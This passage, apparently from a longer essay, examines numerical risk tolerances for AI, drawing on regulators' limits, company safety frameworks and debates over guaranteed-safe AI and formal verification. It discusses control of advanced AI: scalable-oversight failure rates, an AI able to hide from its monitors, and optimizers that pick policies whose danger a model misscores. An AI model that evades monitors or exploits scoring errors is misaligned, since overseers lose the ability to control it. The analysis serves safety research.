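Regulators who choose a steeper line are treating one huge accident as worse than many small ones with the same total death toll. A million pumps with independent faults might between them kill about one patient a year. If the pumps instead shared a software fault, it might kill a patient on every pump at once, but only once in a million years. Both designs kill about one person a year on average. If the line permits one accident a year that kills one person, and the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever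 the number of deaths rises tenfold, both designs just pass. If the frequency falls a hundredfold instead, an accident with a million deaths may happen only once in a trillion years, so the shared fault is a million times too frequent.

Limits on acceptable risk vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British limits on transporting dangerous substances set the threshold for unacceptable risk at 1 in 10,000 a year, while Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations set it at 1 in a billion. These thresholds differ by a factor of 100,000, though some of the gap may come from the different activities covered.

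Regulators agree more about risk to individuals, for which many use a limit of 1 in a million a year. Koessler and colleagues think most regulators copied their limits from other industries or countries. Few seem to have weighed costs and benefits systematically. The pump's bound of 1 in a million is therefore a familiar figure, but that alone is little reason to accept it.

### What AI companies and governments have stated

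At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their AI would be intolerable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve safety policies that companies had published as a result. None stated a risk tolerance that combined severity with probability, and none described a process for choosing one.

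xAI and OpenAI set thresholds for how severe a harm would have to be, but neither said how likely such a harm could be before the company would stop. xAI's threshold was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's was thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If an event that met OpenAI's threshold killed 5,000 people, a 1 in 100 chance of it would mean 50 expected deaths, and a 1 in a million chance would mean 0.005.

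Verbal ratings leave the same gap. Meta aimed to reduce risks to "moderate" levels without defining the word, and Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm". A company that calls a risk "low" might mean either of the figures above.

Stelling and colleagues scored documents, not what companies do in private, and their criteria came from an earlier framework that one of them had helped to write. The overall scores, such as 34% for Anthropic and 8% for Cohere, are open to reasonable dispute. The finding that probabilities were missing is easier to check, because a policy either contains one or doesn't. In February 2026, however, Anthropic replaced the policy they had scored, and that August Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its own.

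Most companies use capability thresholds instead, which describe what a model can do and trigger stricter safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Engineers can test for that ability, but they can't infer from it how likely anyone is to use it to cause a disaster.

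OpenAI's later statements follow the same pattern. In November 2026 OpenAI said that it evaluates at each stage whether its protections are "sufficient" for a model's capabilities and access, and that a board committee oversees these decisions. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published at the end of that month, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Like the "Critical" threshold, this would limit capability without stating an acceptable probability of harm.

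The law requires more, but not a numerical risk tolerance. Under the European Union's AI Act, measures against the most serious risks from general-purpose AI should take account of "their severity and probability". Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as a violation. It would be hard to show that a company had exceeded its risk tolerance if it had never stated one.

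### Proposed limits for human extinction

Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind guaranteed-safe AI, reasons in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

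The article also gives three industry leaders' estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe: 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai, 20% from Musk and 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Even the lowest is 10 million to 100 million times Russell's limit. His smaller multiple would fit a risk of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Confusing a risk per century with a risk per year can therefore change the multiple a hundredfold, even when the conclusion is the same.

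Russell's starting point is also much stricter than the nuclear industry's record, since reactor cores have melted far more often than his limit for a meltdown would allow. But he then makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter, which is lenient given that extinction would kill everyone. If the British limit for accidents with 1,000 deaths is extended to 8 billion deaths, with the allowed frequency falling in proportion, it becomes about 1 in 80 billion a year. Russell's limits for extinction are 80 to 800 times looser than that. Nobody designed the British limit with extinction in mind, and it ignores people who would never be born, which would be a reason for an even stricter limit.

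Max Tegmark and his co-authors want a numerical estimate of the risk to compare with the acceptable level. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes the name "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. The name refers to a story, which the paper calls apocryphal, that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test after he and his colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of that size would have meant up to 70,000 expected deaths.

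"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" uses games to estimate how often a weaker AI could successfully oversee a stronger one. With a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, where the stronger player would score about 91%, oversight succeeded an estimated 9.4% of the time in a war game and 51.7% in a debate. The implied failure rates, roughly 48% to 91%, are far above any limit in use. Because these figures are extrapolated from games and assume one particular gap, they are better evidence that this method of oversight is weak than that the real risk is 48%.

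They also cover only one attempt at oversight, and the paper stresses that the frequency of attempts matters as much as the risk of each one. If each attempt had a 1% chance of failure and one took place every month, the chance of still being in control after ten years would be about 30%. Limiting the risk of each attempt would therefore do little to limit the total risk unless the number of attempts were also limited.

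### What a number does for a decision

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already accept risks. If a company releases a system that raises the chance of a biological attack by 0.01%, it has accepted that increase, even if nobody calculated it. Writing down a limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that the estimated risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance lets outsiders see when a company relaxes it.

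A tolerance can also help to set capability thresholds, which is the use that Koessler and colleagues recommend most. Suppose a company will accept an extra 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its system helps someone carry out a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people. It estimates a 1% chance each year that a capable group will try. With the system's help, the group's chance of success would rise from 1% to 3%, and safeguards would keep the group from using the system 90% of the time. The extra risk is

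0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00002

or 2 in 100,000, twice the tolerance. The company could improve its safeguards until they work 95% of the time. Or it could set a capability threshold, and hold back any system that raises an attacker's chance of success by more than one percentage point until the safeguards improve.

Testers can get some evidence about the last two factors. The 1% chance of an attempt is largely a guess, and if the real figure is 10%, the extra risk is 20 in 100,000. Governments may have better information about attackers, but companies know more about their systems, so neither can do the calculation well alone.

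Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against numerical limits is that risk estimates are unreliable, since AI has caused few disasters to learn from and engineers don't understand well why it fails. They therefore want the numbers to inform decisions without determining them. Crossing a limit might oblige a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it gives up part of the benefit of having a limit. They would let a company keep a capability threshold that is too loose by its own estimates if the model's benefits are large or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates, and a company under commercial pressure will usually be able to find such a reason.

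Limits also give companies an incentive to produce estimates that fall below them. If the company in the example halved each of its three factors, the result would fall eightfold, to 1 in 400,000, well inside the tolerance, and none of the changes need look outrageous. The Shuttle managers' estimate differed from the engineers' by much more than a factor of eight, even though the managers had no limit to meet.

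One remedy is to have different people, including outsiders, estimate separate steps, so that no one person controls the total. Regulators could also make their own estimates. A sound bound with a certificate also helps, because anyone can check the calculation. Any tampering would then have to be in the model or its inputs, so reviewers could concentrate on those.

Deaths can be counted, but there is no obvious way to weigh them against discrimination or the benefits of a scientific discovery. Shipping regulators worked out how much economic benefit should justify one death by looking at aviation, where they had good statistics and could use companies' revenue as a measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because the value of a basic scientific advance may never show up as revenue.

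Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence". This avoids having to measure every harm in deaths or dollars. But the risks allowed under separate limits add up, as they did for rocket launches. If ten kinds of disaster were each allowed a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, the probability of at least one could be nearly 1 in 10,000 a year.

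### Accepting a risk for other people

A patient can refuse a painkiller pump and put up with the pain, but most people whom an AI disaster would harm have no such choice. Hardly anyone in 1945 knew that physicists had considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, so they had no say either. Setting a numerical limit on risk doesn't solve this problem, and it may make a decision that one company took alone look more legitimate than it was.

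Companies are also badly placed to choose the acceptable level of risk. Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believed the heads of the main AI companies wanted to "disarm" but could not do it alone, because rivals would overtake them and investors would remove them. If he is right, any risk tolerance a company sets for itself will partly reflect what its competitors are doing.

In the version of its safety policy that Stelling and colleagues examined, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released equally dangerous capabilities without them, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a similar clause. Each company could be right about its own contribution, but if ten companies each add a small risk because the other nine are already adding theirs, nobody has decided that the total risk is acceptable.

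Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, and they want a public discussion of what society will accept. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped for collective deliberation, and Ammann has made it a research question for ARIA's programme. The programme seeks ways for diverse groups to deliberate over acceptable risks, and mathematical bargaining methods to combine their preferences.

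John Nash's bargaining solution is the best-known method of this kind. Suppose patients and hospitals score three possible limits for the pump, where 0 means no better than no agreement.

| Limit | Patients | Hospitals | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Middle | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| Loose | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

Adding the scores favours the loose limit, which does almost nothing for patients. Nash's method multiplies them and selects the option with the largest product, here the middle limit. If a group gains nothing from an option, the product is zero, so the method never selects that option when another would benefit everyone.

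The result depends on what happens without an agreement. If hospitals could keep using the pumps without one, they would have less to gain from any deal, and the scores would shift in their favour. This matters for AI because companies can already release systems without agreeing a limit with the public. The method also needs someone to represent people in other countries and people not yet born. Ammann acknowledges that information about what people want may be incomplete or uncertain.

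Good deliberation depends on the figures people receive. Patients on a panel who accept a bound of 1 in a million have not accepted the 1 in 1,000 risk that the hospital faces once it counts the chance that the argument for the bound is flawed. Before deciding, they need to see both figures and an explanation of why the second is much less certain.

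## Is a computable bound an advance on proof, or the same gap under a new name?

If a patient is told that the pump's figure is 1 in a million if the argument for it is sound, but about 1 in 1,000 after allowing for flaws, they might wonder what the smaller figure is for. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI have the same doubt. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a developer of a popular software-testing tool, considers the plan to combine a world model, a specification and a verifier. "You haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit," he says, because the developer must still show that the model matches the world.

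If the charge also covers Friendly AI, it becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A proof of friendliness held only if its specification and its model were right.
2. A harm bound holds only if its specification and its model are right.
3. In both cases, most of the risk comes from what the specification and the model leave out.
4. So only the name has changed.

### What each guarantee depends on

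The first two premises are true, but they hide a difference.

| | Friendliness proof | Harm bound for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| What the claim is about | The AI's goals | The drug level in a modelled patient |
| What the model must describe | A computer chip | The pump and the patient's body |
| What the specification must express | What people would want if they knew more | C stays at or below L |

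The friendliness proof was meant to give more certainty than a harm bound, but about less, because Yudkowsky and his colleagues made no promises about what the AI would do to the world. A harm bound covers outcomes, but it requires a model of the system's surroundings, and most of the difficulty now lies in that model. Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved. This helps with the drug pump, because doctors can measure how fast a patient clears a drug, while nobody can measure what people would want if they knew more. For an AI that acts on a whole economy, the model may be as hard to write as the specification was.

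### Most of the risk is outside the model

The third premise is true in the examples so far. A flaw in the safety argument accounts for about 99.9% of the pump's risk. If there was a 10% chance that the AI's goal was wrong from the start, nearly all of the risk in Friendly AI lay outside the proof. But that 10% is a hundred times the 1 in 1,000 risk left out of the pump's guarantee. Although these figures are invented, they show that two guarantees can both leave out most of the risk and still differ greatly in how much they leave out.

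Bridges are a better test because there are records of how often they collapse. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview, Ammann gives an example of the kind of statement she would like to have for AI, which is that a particular bridge has less than a 1 in a million chance of collapsing within ten years if nobody overloads it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite a collapse rate for real bridges of less than 0.4% per decade, which could be nearly 4,000 in a million. Ammann's figure was only an illustration, but the gap is unsurprising because the recorded rate includes causes that a load calculation leaves out. In 2024, for example, a container ship lost power and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and the collapse killed six people.

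Even so, modern bridges are safer than those of the 1870s. Most of their remaining risk may lie outside the load calculation because the calculation has removed so much of the rest. The third premise can therefore be true of a guarantee that has worked very well, so the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

The conclusion follows only if the part left out is as large as before and as hard to reduce. Engineers can reduce it when they can say what they are worried about. Suppose the pump's extra 1,000 in a million consists of 600 from patients with failing kidneys, 300 from confused units and 100 from causes that nobody has thought of. If the engineers add the first two causes to the model, the computed bound rises from 1 to 901 in a million, although the total risk is unchanged. But the engineers can now see that kidney failure is the largest known source of risk. If halving the maximum rate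 for those patients removes nearly all of that risk, the bound falls to about 301.

Yudkowsky hoped for a 90% chance of getting the goal right, but he could not divide the other 10% into parts that somebody could fix. The engineers have the same problem with their last 100 in a million. How much a bound improves on a proof therefore depends on how many of the dangers people can identify. Ammann's co-author Ben Goldhaber mostly defends the approach for narrow areas such as power grids. The interviewer thought it clearly suited self-driving cars but was "fuzzier" for general systems like language models.

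### The product that proof was meant to avoid

Yudkowsky wanted proofs because small independent chances of error multiply. But the formula that gave the pump's hourly ε, from a footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues, brings the same product back. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a full proof meets its specification over n steps with probability at least

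(1 − ε)ⁿ

The proof guarantees that nothing goes wrong at any step where the model is right, so any loss of certainty comes from errors in the model. Strictly, ε must bound the chance of a model error at each step, given that the model has been right so far. Without that condition, the engineers can only add up the chances of error, which gives the slightly lower figure of 1 − nε.

A friendliness proof would also have had an ε, but a tiny one, to cover errors in the computer chip. Nurses, patients and hackers are much less predictable than transistors, so a claim about the ward brings back the compounding of ε that a claim about code had nearly removed.

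The formula can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose the engineers think there is a 1% chance that their figure for the patient's clearance rate was wrong from the start, and that nothing else could be wrong. The model is then wrong with probability 1% at every step. After a year of hourly steps, the formula's lower bound on the probability of success is less than 1 in 10³⁸. The real probability is still 99%, because any mistake is the same one every hour. Engineers should therefore separate doubts about fixed facts from doubts about a changing world, since only the latter compound.

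They can also lower ε after the pump is in use. If monitors catch 99% of departures from the model in time for the backup controller to take over, the yearly chance of failure with an ε of 1 in a million falls from as much as 0.87% to less than 0.01%. Yudkowsky expected no such chance to recover once an AI had damaged its own goals. A harm bound for an AI that could hide from its monitors would also have to hold without that chance.

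### Picking the policy that looks safest

The footnote's formula fits errors that turn up by accident, but an AI that searches for the plan with the best score will find the model's errors much more often than that.

Suppose an AI compares 1,000 policies for running the pump. Each policy has an independent 1% chance of being a dangerous one that the model wrongly scores as harmless. The model scores the rest correctly, and each of those has some risk above zero. If the AI picks a policy at random, it has a 1% chance of getting a wrongly scored one. If it picks the policy with the lowest score, it gets a wrongly scored one whenever the thousand include at least one, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%.

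| Policies compared | Chance that the lowest score is a mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

If a model is 99% accurate and a wrongly scored policy causes an overdose 1 time in 10, searching through 1,000 policies raises the overdose risk from scoring mistakes about a hundredfold, to nearly 1 in 10. The risk rises even though the model's accuracy stays the same.

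Requiring a system to meet a fixed threshold is safer than selecting for the lowest score. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so improving the score further gains nothing. If 490 policies pass correctly and 10 pass by mistake, a policy chosen from them at random has a 2% chance of being one of the mistakes. But the choice is rarely random. If the AI takes the most profitable policy that passes, and recklessness is profitable, it will tend to pick one of those ten. Similarly, the arms with the highest rewards in Bengio's simulated slot machine were the most dangerous.

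A sound worst-case bound avoids the problem if it holds for every policy. Suppose the engineers score each policy by the highest risk that any model in their set gives it, and the true model is in the set. Every score, including the lowest, is then at least as high as the policy's true risk, so the AI can search a million policies without finding one whose risk the engineers have underestimated. The theorem about the pump's limiter also holds for every policy, since it covers every sequence of rates that a policy could request. If the true model is missing from the set, some scores may be too low, and the search will favour those policies.

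Limits based on testing need a correction when many policies are tested. If 1,000 policies were all just over the permitted risk, about 50 of them would still pass a test at 95% confidence. To be 95% confident about all 1,000 at once, engineers have to cut each one's chance of passing by luck from 5% to 0.005%. Each policy then needs about 9.9/p trials without a failure instead of 3/p, where p is the permitted risk. For a million policies, each needs about 16.8/p. Guarding against luck therefore takes fairly few extra trials, but more of them won't reveal a mistake in the simulator, because it recurs in every trial.

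### "Every method has assumptions"

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about world models by arguing that every plan for safe AI rests on assumptions, and that a world model only makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it at all.

The first point is correct, but methods can differ in how many assumptions they need and how doubtful those are. The second point is too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked. They assumed that future patients would resemble past ones, which is a much weaker assumption than a theory of the body. Dalrymple and colleagues have a stronger case when the permitted risk is tiny or the disaster can happen only once, because nobody can run enough trials. In those cases, the alternative to an explicit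 model is usually a set of unwritten assumptions.

They also suggest that a model of the world may be simpler than the AI that acts in it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write a page that explains how to play like a grandmaster. This is a good reason to check an AI's moves against the rules instead of trying to understand its thinking, and it avoids Hatfield-Dodds's separate complaint that the billions of numbers inside a modern AI are too many to reason about. But the rules of chess describe everything that can happen in a game, while the pump's equation, which also fits on a page, leaves out most of what happens in the patient's body.

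Stating assumptions explicitly makes people safer only if someone checks them and corrects the mistakes. Suppose an assumption has a 1% chance of being wrong, reviewers would notice the mistake half the time, and the company would correct 80% of the mistakes they noticed. Writing the assumption down then reduces the chance of an uncorrected mistake from 1% to 0.6%. If nobody reads it, the chance stays at 1%. Boeing wrote down its assumption about how pilots would react, but nobody tested it properly until after two airliners had crashed.

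Making assumptions visible can even do harm. If a certificate persuades hospitals to connect the AI to ten times as many pumps, the expected number of overdoses from that one assumption rises sixfold, even after the reviewers' work. Attackers can also read the list of assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues expect regulators and the public to challenge the assumptions, as they do in other dangerous industries, but such challenges protect people only if regulators can also stop a system.

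Hatfield-Dodds would prefer developers to spend their time on "threat modelling directly", asking what could go wrong and why they think it won't. That may well be more useful than an equation for an agent with an internet connection. But the pump's equation gave the limiter's setting, kVL, which a list of possible failures would not have done.

### Dickson and Omohundro

The argument over guaranteed-safe AI grew sharper because some supporters of the idea had gone back to absolute language. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro published *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. They proposed that powerful hardware should run only AI with a proof that it met set requirements, such as never lying and never escaping. "No matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible," they wrote. Muehlhauser's institute had been avoiding such language ten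 years earlier.

Something proved impossible in a model may still happen in the real system, as row-hammer attacks on computer memory showed. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed addressing this by extending the proofs down to the physics of the hardware. Both also co-authored the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which allows probabilistic guarantees.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued against both papers. One of his examples was the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that its software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the guarantee did not cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

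Dickson also doubted that anyone could model the dangers people fear most. He argued that scientists would have to simulate a human body for years to know precisely what a new virus would do. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells.

The 2024 paper mentions DNA synthesizers that cannot make *certain* pathogens, and its DNA synthesis example would also check the risk from any given sequence. One commenter on Dickson's post cited the first idea to complain that he was attacking a plan nobody had proposed. Dickson's objection is strong against the general risk check but weak against a synthesizer that cannot make smallpox.

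Omohundro replied in the discussion that he had the simpler machine in mind. It would make only sequences that a governing body had approved with a digital signature, and the proof would show that it cannot work without one. This seems achievable and worth having, but the governing body would still have to judge which sequences are harmful. If it approved a harmful one by mistake, people might die even though the proof was correct.

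He also denied that proofs need detailed simulations. For a weight on an ideal spring, a short calculation shows that the total energy never changes, which limits how far the weight can ever swing. The proof about the pump's limiter is similar. Both rely on a simple law, and nobody knows of one for how people will respond to a chatbot.

Omohundro pointed to the world's five million bridges, which engineers build by rules that a proof checker could enforce. Another commenter answered that the rules work because the builders want the bridge to stand, and that he could follow every rule and still design one that fell down. This is the selection problem again, with a human doing the searching. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would not withstand a powerful adversary, and saw this as a reason for proofs that cover everything a specified class of attackers could do. But that class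 is hard to specify. As a third commenter pointed out, programmers can prove how their own program behaves, but to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's server, they would need a description of everybody else's software.

Omohundro argued at one point that formal methods were "not optional", because by Gödel's completeness theorem any safety property that a system really has can be proved. But the theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that are true in every situation that fits the axioms. If a pump is safe in the actual hospital but unsafe in an imaginary one that fits the same axioms, no proof of its safety exists. A proof therefore exists only if people have written enough of the truth about the hospital into the axioms, which Dickson doubted they could do.

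### Does a weaker guarantee cost less?

When a commenter objected that the 2024 paper doesn't demand a failure rate of zero, Dickson replied that only something close to zero would be interesting, because a synthesizer that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is not safe when one success is enough. This is a sound objection to a failure rate averaged over all requests, since an attacker will not send an average request. A failure rate of at most 1 in a million for every possible request would be much more useful, since somebody who tried 1,000 times would have at most a 0.1% chance of success.

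Dickson also suspected that a model good enough for 50% confidence would need nearly as much detail as one good enough for 100%. If so, a bound is no advance on proof, because developers would do almost the same work for a weaker result. He is probably right about the harmfulness of arbitrary DNA. The pump's engineers did get their guarantee with little work, but by making a claim about the drug level instead of the patient's welfare. Accepting a small probability of failure let them include faults such as a broken limiter, but it did not remove the need to model the patient.

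By the end of the discussion, Omohundro and Dickson were closer than their titles suggest. Omohundro wrote that physical failures can't be prevented in general, but that engineers can accurately bound their probability. Dickson thought verified code was worthwhile for AI systems that run power plants and water treatment. He had expected AI to help with finding proofs much sooner than with modelling the world. That is consistent with ARIA's later decision to concentrate on verified software, where the model mainly describes what an attacker can do.

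Dalrymple and colleagues still disagreed with Dickson about who could check a certificate. They hope that rivals who distrust each other could rely on certificates, and compare this with the verification of nuclear treaties. Dickson objected that a proof about a machine doesn't establish that the machine you are using is the one in the proof. Someone would have to inspect the hardware repeatedly, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect anything. Nuclear treaties, too, often depend on inspectors who visit the sites.

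### Limits that better engineering would not remove

Others have since argued that the absolute version is impossible in principle. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can meet all three definitions.

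An argument in the style of Alan Turing shows how such a conflict can arise. A program gives the AI an hour to say whether the program will ever stop. If the AI answers yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops. Either answer would be false, so a safe AI must decline to answer, and the program then stops. A person who trusts the AI never to be wrong can work this out and correctly answer a question that the AI could not.

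The conflict depends on the words "never" and "always". If the AI may fall short on one question in a million, the trick question can be that one. A probabilistic guarantee is more than a new name for an absolute one, because it can exist where the absolute one is contradictory. But safety is defined here in terms of false claims rather than harm, and an AI does no harm by declining to answer a trick question.

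Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that attempts to specify correct behaviour face fundamental limits as well as practical ones. The paper reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Engineers can often avoid the worst cases by designing systems that are easy to verify, and chip designers routinely solve problems of this kind. One proof that a circuit divides numbers correctly took a computer seven and a half hours, and it has to be run only once. Faster computers would help with larger circuits, but they would not answer Hatfield-Dodds or Dickson, because somebody still has to measure whether a patient's kidneys clear the drug as fast as the equation assumes.
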